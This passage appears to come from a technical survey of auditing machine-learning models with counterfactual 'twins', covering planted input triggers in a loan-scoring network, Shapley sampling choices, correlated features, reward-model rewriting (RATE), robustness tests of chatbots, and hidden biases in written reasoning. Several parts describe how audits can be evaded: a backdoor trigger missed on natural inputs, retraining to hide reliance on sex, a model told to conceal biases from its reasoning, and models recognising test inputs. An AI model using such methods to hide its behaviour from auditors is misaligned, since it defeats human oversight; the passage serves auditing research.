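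The network learned its response to 00007 from data, and the response is perfectly reliable. It therefore belongs in the explanation by Hase and colleagues' standard, that an explanation should reflect what the network learned. The usual reason for ignoring behaviour off the support, that the outputs are arbitrary, doesn't apply here. It applies to inputs such as pregnant men, about which training gave the network no information.

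The data that define the support therefore matter. If the auditor fits the generator to the lender's training file, and the 500 invented borrowers are among a million records, about 0.05% of twins might have the trigger. A sample of 1,000 twins would then include it about 40% of the time. Checking the file against a list of real postcodes would be quicker and more certain.

A trigger can also be a combination of ordinary values. Shuffling can find some of these, and it finds network C's bonus immediately. But suppose the trigger requires one particular value in each of four fields, and each field has 100 equally likely values. Changing one field at a time will find the trigger only if the other three fields already have the right values. A million random combinations would have only about a 1% chance of including the right one.

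So when a test with exact twins finds no change, the auditor can conclude only that changes are rare on natural applications. That is useful for checking whether the network uses postcode for ordinary applicants, but it gives no protection against a person who chooses the input. Someone who knows the trigger can use it every time. A fraudster who discovers network C's bonus can claim a false address, whether someone planted the bonus or training produced it by accident.

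Testing more strange inputs is worthwhile, but a rejection there is hard to interpret because most flexible networks will respond to almost any feature on some input. The auditor therefore has to look for large changes in the output that somebody could exploit. Finding none doesn't rule them out unless the search covered every possible input.

For a form with a few fields, the lender can instead control what reaches the network. It can refuse postcodes that don't exist and send applications with a mismatch above 3 to staff, which would affect about two honest applicants in a million. These checks would disable both the planted trigger and network C's bonus. A chatbot's operator has no comparable list of acceptable prompts, so a clean result on ordinary prompts doesn't show how the model would respond to a prompt designed to trigger bad behaviour.

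## Correlated features and what counts as a causal effect

An auditor testing a network can score an application, change only the postcode and score it again. If the network stays the same in between, only the postcode can explain a difference between the scores. Medical researchers can't test a drug this way, because they never learn what would have happened to a treated patient without it. They have to compare different patients, who may also differ in other ways that affect recovery.

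Researchers who study causation call such a change an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines the intervention do(Z = z′) as replacing the value Z would have taken from its own causes with a chosen value z′. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) distinguishes an intervention from a counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a particular case already observed. Counterfactuals about people involve guesses about unrecorded circumstances, but a deterministic network has none, so the auditor can answer the counterfactual by running the network on the altered application.

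The auditor has to compare the network's outputs for the real input and its twin, because a feature can affect an internal unit without affecting the output. Mueller (2024) warns in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that causal effects inside a network are often not transitive. Suppose one internal unit computes income plus postcode, another computes income minus postcode, and the output adds the two. Changing the postcode changes the first unit, and changing the first unit alone changes the output, but the output is always twice the income, whatever the postcode.

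### Effects on the score and effects on the borrower

Changing a feature in a model's input can change the prediction without changing anything in the world. Editing the postcode on an application, for example, doesn't change where the applicant lives. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the example of ice cream and drowning. A model that has learned to predict drownings from ice cream sales will predict more drownings if someone raises the sales figure, even though selling more ice cream doesn't cause drownings.

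They also prove that in an ideal case the two kinds of effect go together, so that a feature affects the model's output on average if and only if it is a direct cause of the real outcome. This requires that:

- no relevant variable is unobserved
- none of the features is a consequence of the outcome
- the model reproduces the true probabilities exactly
- the statistical dependencies in the data match the causal structure

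A lender can usually ensure that the second condition holds, since repayment comes after the application. The first condition is much less likely to hold. In the earlier example, family wealth influenced both postcode and repayment.

Even the direction of an effect can mislead. Suppose repayment depends only on an applicant's steady salary, but the form asks for total income and last year's bonus. A good network will subtract the bonus from the total. If the auditor raises the bonus and leaves the total alone, the score falls because the implied salary is smaller. The auditor could wrongly conclude that bonuses make people worse borrowers. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show that such misleading associations can arise with only two features, and argue that correcting them takes causal knowledge about where the data came from.

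Actually moving house would also change other entries on the form. If rents are lower in the new district and the network scores people by rent, moving changes the score even if the network ignores postcode. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes the general pattern that a variable's causal effect can disappear once we hold fixed the variable through which it acts. A twin keeps the rent fixed, so it measures the effect of retyping the postcode rather than of moving house.

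### What to do with the features left out

The longest-running dispute about correlated features concerns Shapley values, which divide the network's output among the features. Calculating them requires the expected output when only some features are known, so an analyst must choose how to fill in the rest. Marginal sampling draws the missing values from the whole population, while conditional sampling draws them only from inputs that share the known values.

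Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal sampling:

1. The question is how the output of this system responds to its inputs. The inputs are causes and the output is their effect, whatever causes what outside the computer.
2. An applicant's true postcode and the postcode fed to the network are separate variables that normally agree. Someone can set the network's input to another value without changing the true one.
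3. The contribution of the known features is therefore the average result of setting those inputs to the applicant's values.
4. Setting some inputs leaves the rest alone. They keep the joint distribution they have in the whole population, including any correlations among themselves.
5. The unknown features should therefore come from that distribution, without conditioning on the known ones.

The choice matters a lot for Network A, which outputs income (x2) and ignores postcode (x1). As before, both features have mean 0, and their correlation is 0.8.

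| Known features | Expected output, conditional sampling | Expected output, marginal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| postcode only | 0.8 · x1 | 0 |
| income only | x2 | x2 |
| both | x2 | x2 |

With two features, the Shapley value of postcode is the average of what it adds when nothing else is known and what it adds when income is known. Under conditional sampling this is (0.8 · x1 + 0) / 2, or 0.4 · x1. For an applicant whose postcode is one standard deviation above average, postcode therefore has a Shapley value of 0.4 points, even though the network does not use it. Under marginal sampling the value is zero.

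*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the general formula for a linear model with two such features: the ignored feature gets half the product of the correlation, the other feature's coefficient and the ignored feature's own value. Rozenfeld also found that for two features, the conditional Shapley value is exactly the average of two causal calculations, one assuming that postcode causes income and the other assuming the reverse. On this view, conditional sampling treats correlation as causation in both directions.

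Janzing and colleagues supported their argument with experiments on linear models, where marginal sampling came closer to the correct attributions. But they defined the correct attribution as the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, which for a linear model is the marginal Shapley value. The experiments could therefore hardly have shown that conditional sampling was better, though they do show how far apart the two methods can be.

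### The case for conditional sampling

Few people deny that a network's inputs cause its output, but supporters of conditional sampling doubt that an explanation should describe what happens when inputs are set independently. Their most familiar objection is that marginal sampling creates unrealistic inputs. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give another in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If the features are tightly related, many different formulas give identical outputs on all real data. Marginal Shapley values can differ between these formulas, while conditional ones are always the same.

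They argue that this makes it possible to hide discrimination. If an applicant's sex could be worked out from the other features, a lender could replace a network that uses sex directly with one that infers it from those features. Every real applicant would get the same score, but the marginal Shapley value of sex would drop to zero.

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. The marginal Shapley value of sex fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for the two networks.

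That much agreement could also mean that the original network made little use of sex in the first place. The zero is correct if the question is whether the second network reads the entry for sex. It doesn't show whether men and women still get different predictions, but someone who wants to know that can compare the average predictions for men and women, without Shapley values. As Raskutti and colleagues point out, demographic parity, a well-known fairness criterion, is about exactly this kind of association.

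In another experiment by Frye and colleagues, an algorithm had to detect outliers among records with 20 features. In normal records all the features agreed, and in outliers the first five disagreed with the rest. Marginal explanations failed to rank those five highest for a quarter of outliers when the data had little noise, and for two thirds when the data had the most. Conditional explanations failed far less often. This is good evidence that conditional sampling identifies what is odd about a record. But Frye and colleagues judged the explanations by how the data had been generated, and the detector may also have relied on other features.

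Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the sampling method by purpose, using marginal sampling to be true to the model and conditional sampling to be true to the data. In their experiments, described at the start, marginal sampling did better on the loan data and conditional sampling did better on the gene data.

The loan result was close to inevitable because the model was a logistic regression, and setting one of its features to the average changes the log-odds of default by exactly that feature's marginal Shapley value. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues found that marginal values also recovered more genes when they switched to an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. So an investigator who wants to learn about the data can sometimes change the model instead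 of the explanation method.

Marginal sampling is now common. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP use it by default.

### Why a twin gives no credit to an ignored feature

Janzing and colleagues' criticism doesn't apply to twins, even though twins also come from a conditional distribution, because the postcode is redrawn conditional on income rather than the reverse. A conditional Shapley value holds the postcode fixed and lets income vary with it, so the output of network A can change because of income. A twin has the same income as the real input, so network A gives it the same score whatever the new postcode is.

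The two calculations overlap only at the last step of a conditional Shapley calculation, which adds the tested feature when all the others are already known. The feature's contribution at that step is the real output minus the average output over exact twins, which is always zero for a feature the network ignores. The false credit therefore comes only from steps where some other feature is still unknown. Those steps are also why SHAP-XRT can reject the null hypothesis for an ignored feature.

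Each comparison with a twin is therefore an intervention on a single input, as it would be if the new postcode were drawn from the whole population. The choice of distribution only affects which interventions are averaged. For network B, which outputs the postcode, the average change is 1.13 with draws from the whole population (marginal draws) and 0.68 with conditional draws. Both are causal effects on the score, and the smaller one describes postcode changes that are plausible for people with the applicant's income.

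Pairing also avoids cancellation. Raskutti and colleagues note that a feature that matters can have a Shapley value of zero because positive contributions in some steps cancel negative ones in others. Absolute changes cannot cancel, so their average is zero only if every change is zero.

### When two features are nearly the same

Conditioning on all the other features can hide the network's use of a feature that they fully determine. Suppose a lender's form records the applicant's postcode, and a credit agency supplies it again, so that the two entries are identical for every applicant. Redrawing one entry given the other always returns the same value, so every exact twin is a copy of the real application. The test therefore can't detect that a network scores people by the first entry alone, however many applicants the auditor tests.

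No other test that uses only real applications could catch it either, because networks that output the first entry, the second entry or their average all give identical outputs on such data. As in the earlier example of x1 − x2, the output can be conditionally independent of a feature that appears in its formula. Raskutti and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for a smooth function of the features if, among other conditions, the tested feature still varies once the others are known.

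An inaccurate generator might accidentally reveal that the network uses the feature by producing an application with two different postcodes, but that would disprove only the function null.

Near-duplicate features cause a milder version of the problem. If postcode and income have correlation r, the average change in network B's score between an applicant and an exact twin is 1.13 · √(1 − r²).

| Correlation of postcode and income | Average change in B's score | Applicants whose score changes by more than 0.5 |
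|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 | 72% |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 56% |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

The network is the same in every row and uses only postcode. At a correlation of 0.99, an auditor who ignores changes below 0.5 would find that postcode hardly matters. This is true of score differences between people with the same income, since they then live in very similar postcodes and so get very similar scores. But it reveals little about how the network works. To measure how the network responds to postcode itself, the auditor can divide each change in score by the change in postcode that produced it. For network B, this ratio is 1 at every correlation below 1.

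Correlation causes more problems for tests of the label null. By the formula from Katsevich and Ramdas, these tests need about 50 times as many records when the correlation is 0.99 as when it is zero. The generator also has to be more accurate, because postcodes vary less at a given income as the correlation rises. An error of 0.05 in the generator's mean is about a twelfth of that spread when the correlation is 0.8, and about a third when it is 0.99.

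Low power from correlation is easy to confuse with overdetermination, which Mueller describes as a general weakness of changing one thing at a time. If a network refuses anyone with either a recent default or a court judgment, changing one of these makes no difference to an applicant who has both. The network uses both features, but the test fails to detect this for that applicant even if the features are uncorrelated. The test can still succeed on applicants who have only one of the two, but there are no such applicants when the features are duplicates.

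### Testing features as a group

The natural remedy is to redraw the related features as a group, given all the other features. The two postcode entries then change together, every twin is realistic, and the output of a network that uses either entry will change.

A group of correlated features needs its own null hypothesis, that no realistic change to its members changes the output. Testing each member separately can't show that the group is irrelevant, because duplicate features always appear irrelevant when tested individually.

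Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, arrange features in a tree, with single features at the ends of the branches and larger and larger groups towards the root. In a model that predicts asthma attacks from health records, for instance, two specific diagnoses of an inflamed oesophagus might belong to a group for that condition, which belongs to a larger group for diseases of the oesophagus. The method works from the root down:

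1. Alter every feature in a group and measure the change in the model's error on each held-out record.
2. Use a paired test to decide whether the error generally rises.
3. If it does, test the smaller groups inside it, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false discoveries. If it doesn't, go no further down that branch.
4. Report the smallest groups that still pass.

If two diagnoses carry the same information, the method can stop at the group that contains both, which is as precise as the data allow. The asthma model had 8,740 such hypotheses. Lee and colleagues altered features by erasing or shuffling them, but an auditor could use twins for this first step. Their guarantee assumes that groups with the same parent have independent p-values, which is doubtful when features are correlated. In their main simulation, they drew the features independently. *A generalized e-value feature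 detection method with FDR control at multiple resolutions* (2024) takes a related approach to the label null, controlling the false discovery rate separately at each level of grouping.

A group test can't show which member of the group the network uses. If the auditor redraws postcode and income together in the toy example, the scores of networks A and B both change by 1.13 on average, although the networks have no input in common. To tell them apart when the features are identical in all real data, the auditor would have to give the two entries different values and see which one the score follows. That shows what the network computes on an impossible application, and the answer may be an accident of training. The answer starts to matter if the entries later differ in real applications, for example because the credit agency is slow to record that people have moved.

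Testing correlated features as a group doesn't always detect their effect, either. In simulations where two correlated features pushed the output in opposite directions, *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (2025) found that the group's importance also shrank to zero as the correlation approached 1. The same happens with twins for a network that outputs x1 − x2, because the output is always zero on real inputs when the two features are identical.

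The auditor also has to choose the groups. Most details on a loan application are somewhat correlated, so if the auditor keeps adding features until nothing outside the group predicts what is in it, the group may include the whole form.

### No ranking suits every retrained network

Correlation also makes explanations change when someone retrains a model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be all of the following:

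- faithful, which means that it puts one feature above another whenever the model in question gives it more importance
- stable, which means that it is the same for every model the training process could produce
- complete, which means that it never leaves two features tied

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training could produce one model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. This is called the Rashomon property. The proof takes only a few lines, and networks A and B illustrate it. A relies on income and B on postcode. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both networks, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is wrong about one of them.

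Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature-importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their solution is to train at least 25 models, average the importance scores, and report a tie between features that the models use interchangeably. The resulting ranking is incomplete because it doesn't order tied features.

Conditional Shapley values don't avoid the problem if the two features have equal effects on the outcome and equivalent positions in the causal structure. If the effects differ enough, the ranking becomes stable, but it is unclear how large the difference must be. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.5 between the effects, rankings reversed 40% of the time in one of their experiments and never in another. They also warn that the software they used only approximates causal Shapley values.

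They conclude that when an auditor searches for a stand-in for a protected characteristic using Shapley values from a single model, the result can depend on chance. In their example, two models are trained on the same data from different random starts, and a postcode that stands in for race is the third most important feature in one and the eighth in the other.

But the two results describe different models, and both may be right. If one training run produces network A, which ignores postcode, and another produces network B, which uses it, an audit should find that difference. The lender makes its decisions with one of these networks, and its applicants are entitled to an explanation of that one. An average over 25 models could show two features tied even if they are not tied in any of the models.

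The theorem therefore doesn't limit a test of one finished network. Such a test covers only that network, and it checks whether each feature has an effect without ranking the features. The test loses power with near-duplicate features because the twins barely differ from the originals, not because of the theorem.

A result may no longer hold after the network is retrained. If the lender updates its network every month, the auditor has to either repeat the test every month or test the training procedure by running it many times and reporting how many of the resulting networks use postcode.

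### What the auditor can write

Suppose the auditor makes exact twins of a sample of applications, and some scores change. The auditor can then write:

> For some applications, replacing only the postcode with one that occurs among applicants with the same other details changes the score this network gives.

This is a causal statement, and it needs no assumption about why people live where they do. If the auditor isn't sure of the generator, the auditor must drop the words about what occurs among similar applicants, leaving only a rejection of the function null. Neither version implies that moving house would change the applicant's score or their chance of repaying.

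If no score changes, the auditor can't write:

> This network does not use postcode.

The auditor can only give an upper limit on how common such changes are, like the 0.3% calculated earlier for 1,000 applicants. The auditor should also report how much the twins' postcodes differed from the real ones. If they hardly differed, because the town or another entry almost determines the postcode, even a network that uses only the postcode could have produced nearly the same result.

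## Concepts in text and images, where an edit changes more than its target

An auditor can change a postcode by overwriting one entry on a form. If the network also reads a letter explaining why the applicant needs the loan, the auditor may want to test whether the letter's politeness affects the score. To make the letter less polite, the auditor has to replace words, and the new words will probably also differ in length and formality. Images have the same problem, since making a face look older changes the skin, the hair and perhaps how healthy the person looks.

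In the cases so far, a poor generator could not cause a false rejection of the function null as long as it changed only the tested feature. With text and images, an edit can change other features too, so false rejections become possible. For example, a network that does not use politeness but scores short letters higher will respond to a ruder twin if the twin is also shorter.

Even a seemingly simple edit, such as changing a patient's gender, can also change the length of a text. Replacing "Mr" with "Ms" leaves the length unchanged, but replacing "he" with "she" adds one letter, and replacing "male" with "female" adds two. A network that only counted letters would therefore seem to respond to gender in some texts and not in others.

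### Different ways of making the same change

The condition that fails is sometimes called treatment variation irrelevance in epidemiology, as *Extending the sufficient component cause model* notes. To speak of the effect of a treatment, epidemiologists need each person to have one definite outcome under it, so the treatment must work the same way however the person came to receive it. According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, versions of a treatment may differ as long as the differences don't meaningfully change the effect. For example, a tablet and a syrup can count as one treatment if they work equally well.

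Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, apply this condition to language models. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who tested diffusion models.) Any edit that changes a patient's gender also changes the wording, and a model may respond to either. The auditor can still make a causal claim about the edit, such as "replacing these four words changed the diagnosis". But this doesn't show that gender changed the diagnosis, because a differently worded edit could have changed the patient's gender without affecting the diagnosis.

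The causal literature offers three remedies. The investigator can define the change so narrowly that every remaining version of it has the same effect, try many versions and check that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect over versions.

### Rewriting twice

Averaging over versions works only if the rewriter's unintended changes don't add their own effect. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) propose a way to cancel this effect. They study reward models, networks that score a chatbot's responses so that developers can train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring ones. They want to know how much an attribute such as length or positive sentiment affects the score.

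W is 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it does not. R(y) is the reward for response y, and Re(y, w) is the rewrite of y that a language model produces when told to set the attribute to w and change nothing else.

Comparing each original with its rewrite can mislead when the rewriter changes more than the intended attribute. In one experiment, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. A review that started with "It" and was full of typos had a reward of −7.6. The rewriter made it start with "Great" but also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. The typos were almost certainly responsible for the 2-point difference, which the comparison would attribute to the vowel.

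RATE rewrites the rewrite to restore the attribute, then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. The estimated effect for one response is:

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it does not

For the review above, the second rewrite started with "It" again, had no typos and scored −5.6. The estimated effect is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

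The average over originals with the attribute estimates the attribute's effect on responses that have it, and the average over the other originals estimates its effect on responses that don't. These two effects can differ. The mean of the two averages, weighted by group size, estimates the overall effect.

Reber and colleagues prove that the averages are correct in expectation under two assumptions. Z stands for whatever the rewriter never alters, such as the topic, and V stands for whatever it may alter by accident, such as spelling.

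1. The rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. V has the same distribution after a rewrite towards W = 1 as after one towards W = 0.
2. The reward is a sum, A(W, Z) + B(V), so the accidental changes add or subtract the same amount whatever the attribute is.

Write V′ for the accidental features of the first rewrite and V″ for those of the second. For an original with the attribute, the estimate is then

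A(1, Z) − A(0, Z) + B(V″) − B(V′).

Under the first assumption, B(V″) and B(V′) have the same average, so they cancel on average. Under the second, A(1, Z) − A(0, Z) is also the effect the attribute would have in the original, with its original spelling.

### When the assumptions fail

Examples in Reber and colleagues' appendix show how the first assumption can fail. One positive response listed what a degree in criminal justice can do. When asked for negative sentiment, the rewriter listed what the degree can't do, and the second rewrite turned this back into a favourable list. The reward was 0.107 for the original, 0.039 for the negative version and 0.109 for the second rewrite. Under RATE, the whole difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites is attributed to sentiment, but the negative version also makes different claims, and the reward model may have scored it lower for being unhelpful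 or false. The second rewrite couldn't cancel this change because the claims changed back along with the sentiment.

The proof also assumes that the second rewrite has the same mix of accidental features as the first, even though it starts from a text that the rewriter has already cleaned up. Suppose the rewriter corrects 80% of the typos each time. A review with typos in 30% of its words would have them in 6% after one rewrite and 1.2% after two. RATE therefore overstates the effect for originals with the attribute, because the cleaner second rewrite also has it, and understates the effect for originals without it. The errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are the same size and have the same rate of typos, but not if one group has most of the typos.

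The second assumption fails if the attribute matters more in some texts than in others. Suppose a reward model gives a polite, well-spelled letter 3 points, a polite letter with typos 1 point, and any rude letter 0. Politeness is worth 1 point in a badly spelled letter, but RATE would report 3, the correct effect for the cleaned version, because both letters it compares are well spelled.

The rewriter can change more than spelling. In another printed example, a chatbot had asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". The first rewrite made the reply more positive by explaining what Task Rabbit is, and the second made that explanation less positive. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.031, which includes any reward for answering the question. RATE gives 0.014, but this is the effect of sentiment on an explanation, which may differ from its effect on a request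 to clarify.

### How well rewriting twice works

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In reviews that started with a vowel, they added typos to a growing share of the words. The estimated effect of starting with a vowel became increasingly negative when they compared the two groups of reviews directly or compared originals with single rewrites, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

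They then used a classifier of positive and negative sentiment as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should also be close to zero. They selected about 9,000 reviews so that the correlation between length and positive sentiment ranged from none to perfect. The group comparison's estimates varied widely with the selection. Single rewrites gave estimates near zero that gradually fell, while RATE's estimates remained stable. In a third experiment, on helpfulness, the effect was probably positive, and RATE's estimates again changed least when the mix of responses changed.

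The typo experiment is a favourable test because the first assumption was almost true. The rewriter, GPT-4o, corrected nearly all typos whichever way it was changing the first letter. For attributes such as helpfulness, nobody knows the correct effect, and Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging a rewrite's quality is ultimately subjective.

For widely used reward models, group comparisons gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller ones for sentiment. One model's developers had designed it to correct several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for long responses. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it had seemed, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

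Comparing the second rewrite with the original also checks the rewriter. Both have the same value of the attribute, so a consistent difference in reward must come from something else the rewriter changed. Reber and colleagues found such a difference in a collection of chatbot responses rewritten for sentiment.

Since RATE estimates an average, opposite effects on different responses can cancel out, as in conjoint experiments.

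### Models whose answers vary by chance

A chatbot's answer may change after an edit purely by chance, which is why the method in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* compares many responses to each prompt. Its null hypothesis is that the original and the edited prompt produce the same distribution of responses. The test runs as follows:

1. Collect k responses to each prompt.
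2. Measure how similar the responses to the original prompt are to one another, and how similar they are to the responses to the edited prompt.
3. Compute a statistic T that measures how far apart these two sets of similarities are.
4. Pool all 2k responses, divide them at random into two groups of k, and recompute T. Do this B times.
5. Set p = (1 + number of random divisions with T at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

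Under the null hypothesis, all 2k responses come from one distribution and are exchangeable, so the p-value is valid. Shuffling the similarities instead of the responses would be invalid, because similarities that share a response are correlated.

One experiment began a medical question with "Act as" and a role. Four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, did not significantly change the responses of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Of four unrelated roles, two significantly changed GPT-4's responses and three changed GPT-3.5's. Several small models did not show this pattern. Gemma-2-9B's responses, for instance, changed significantly with three of the medical roles and none of the unrelated ones.

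A large p-value means only that the similarity measure detected no change in the responses. If the measure scores "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" as nearly identical, the test could miss a dangerous change. A small p-value shows that the edit changed the responses, but not which aspect of the edit was responsible. The test will also correctly reject the null hypothesis if rewording a question without changing its meaning shifts the responses.

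### A paraphrase as the control

Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a harmless one. They gave a small version of the model DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not matter. Swapping the gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and paraphrasing one sentence of each question changed 14.1%. The difference was not significant, so the 14.9% does not by itself show bias.

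A fair comparison needs edits of similar size. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) changed in paraphrases of patient descriptions from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one question rose from 6% to 14%. So they had a language model write each paraphrase to change about as many tokens as the edit it was compared with.

They then reanalysed a study that had found medical models sensitive to gender and writing style. It used 100 patient descriptions, four kinds of edit and three questions about treatment. With two models and five measures of change, this made 120 tests. After correction for multiple testing, only five showed a larger effect than a paraphrase did. All five involved the smaller model and the edit that added expressive language, such as exclamations. Even these results are slightly doubtful, because the paraphrases often changed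 fewer tokens than those edits did.

When the edits were compared only with chance variation, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, but 12 of those 14 showed no effect beyond that of a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues note that the two tests use different statistics, which may explain part of the drop.

The method can detect real effects. When the question was whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. Two other models had to name each person's profession in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse") by about 0.5. The shift rarely changed the answer, because the models were usually very confident, but it was far too consistent to be chance.

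### Equal flip rates can hide an effect

The control paraphrases are supposed to preserve meaning, but a slight change of emphasis in a patient's description can reasonably alter a diagnosis. Yang and colleagues point out that this makes their test conservative, since an effect of gender also has to exceed some real effects of meaning. Matching the number of changed tokens doesn't make the changes equally important either. GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases, so they may have a style that a word-for-word gender swap does not.

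A more serious limitation is that a biased model can satisfy the null hypothesis that the gender swap changes answers no more than a paraphrase does. Suppose paraphrasing 1,000 loan applications turns 70 approvals into refusals and 70 refusals into approvals. Suppose also that changing the applicants from men to women turns 140 approvals into refusals and changes no other decisions. Both edits change 14% of the decisions, but only the gender swap consistently harms women.

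Smaller effects are even easier to miss. Suppose any edit moves a score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 2, and making the applicant female also lowers every score by 0.5. The root-mean-square change is then 2.00 for a paraphrase and 2.06 for the gender swap. With 400 applications, the difference in mean squared change is only about 0.6 standard errors, too small to detect. The average signed change for the gender swap is −0.5, which is five standard errors from zero.

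This matters for another of the reanalyses, which covered 70 fictional decisions, each with applicants of different age, race and gender. None of the 14 comparisons with a white, 60-year-old man was significant when tested against the paraphrases. Yet for the larger model, describing the applicant as Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. The tests measured only how much the answers changed, not whether the changes favoured one group more consistently than a paraphrase would.

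The 919 medical questions don't rule out an effect of gender either. The reported p-value of 0.272 implies a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points for the 0.8-point difference, so the gender swap could have changed about three more answers per hundred than a paraphrase did. For a larger model in the same experiment, the gender swap changed 7.4% of answers and the paraphrase 6.0%, with a p-value of 0.038. The larger model's answers changed less often overall, which made the extra effect easier to detect.

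### Biases that models do not mention

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can mislead an auditor who is looking for the influence of gender. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

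Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such influences:

1. A language model reads 30 inputs, such as loan applications, and suggests concepts that might affect decisions. It doesn't see any decisions.
2. For each concept, a language model edits each application in two ways, producing one version with more of the concept and one with less.
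3. A second check discards concepts whose edits seem to change something else too.
4. The tested model decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
5. McNemar's test checks whether the decisions favour one version.
6. Concepts that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the pairs with different decisions are dropped, since the aim is to find unmentioned ones.

McNemar's test uses the same reasoning as the comparison of Black and White names in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. If b of the pairs with different decisions favour the first version and c favour the second, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c). Random changes in the decision occur in both directions, so they don't produce a false result.

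The tests used between 766 and 2,500 inputs per concept, mostly separate from the 30 used to propose the concepts. The pipeline also corrects for the number of concepts tested and for checking the results several times as the sample grows.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion (p < 0.000001). The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. These figures imply that the decision changed in roughly 350 of the 2,500 pairs, with about 220 changes favouring the minority religion and 130 going against it. Counting only changed decisions would have given a rate of 14%, without showing how much of that was noise.

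Across seven models, the main unmentioned preferences were:

| Task | Favoured | Models | Difference in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | ethnic or religious minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
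| Loans | applicants with better English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | formal writing | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| University admission | women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| University admission | ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

An audit limited to race and gender would miss the preference for formal writing. A model missing from a row may still have the preference. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast often discussed applicants' backgrounds openly, so the pipeline dropped many of its concepts as already mentioned.

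To see what the pipeline misses, Arcuschin and colleagues told a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to keep this out of its reasoning. The pipeline found 34 of 40 secret biases and identified the direction of each one correctly. It can't find a concept that nobody suggests, and McNemar's test can't detect one that helps as many applicants as it harms.

The results reflect the named concepts only to the extent that the edits changed nothing else. The check in step 3 removed 42% of the concepts, and Arcuschin and colleagues accept that some of the remaining concepts may still have had flawed edits. For example, an edit that improves the English in a letter may also make the letter clearer. The gender results are more convincing because several separate tests, some using pronouns and some using first names to signal gender, all showed effects in the same direction.

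Only 67% of the detected effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, which is puzzling because all of them passed a stricter test. The intervals may have ignored the pairing of the two versions, which would make them too wide.

### Models that recognise artificial inputs

All these edits produce artificial texts, and language models are fairly good at detecting when a situation is artificial. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and within each of three companies the newest model did best.

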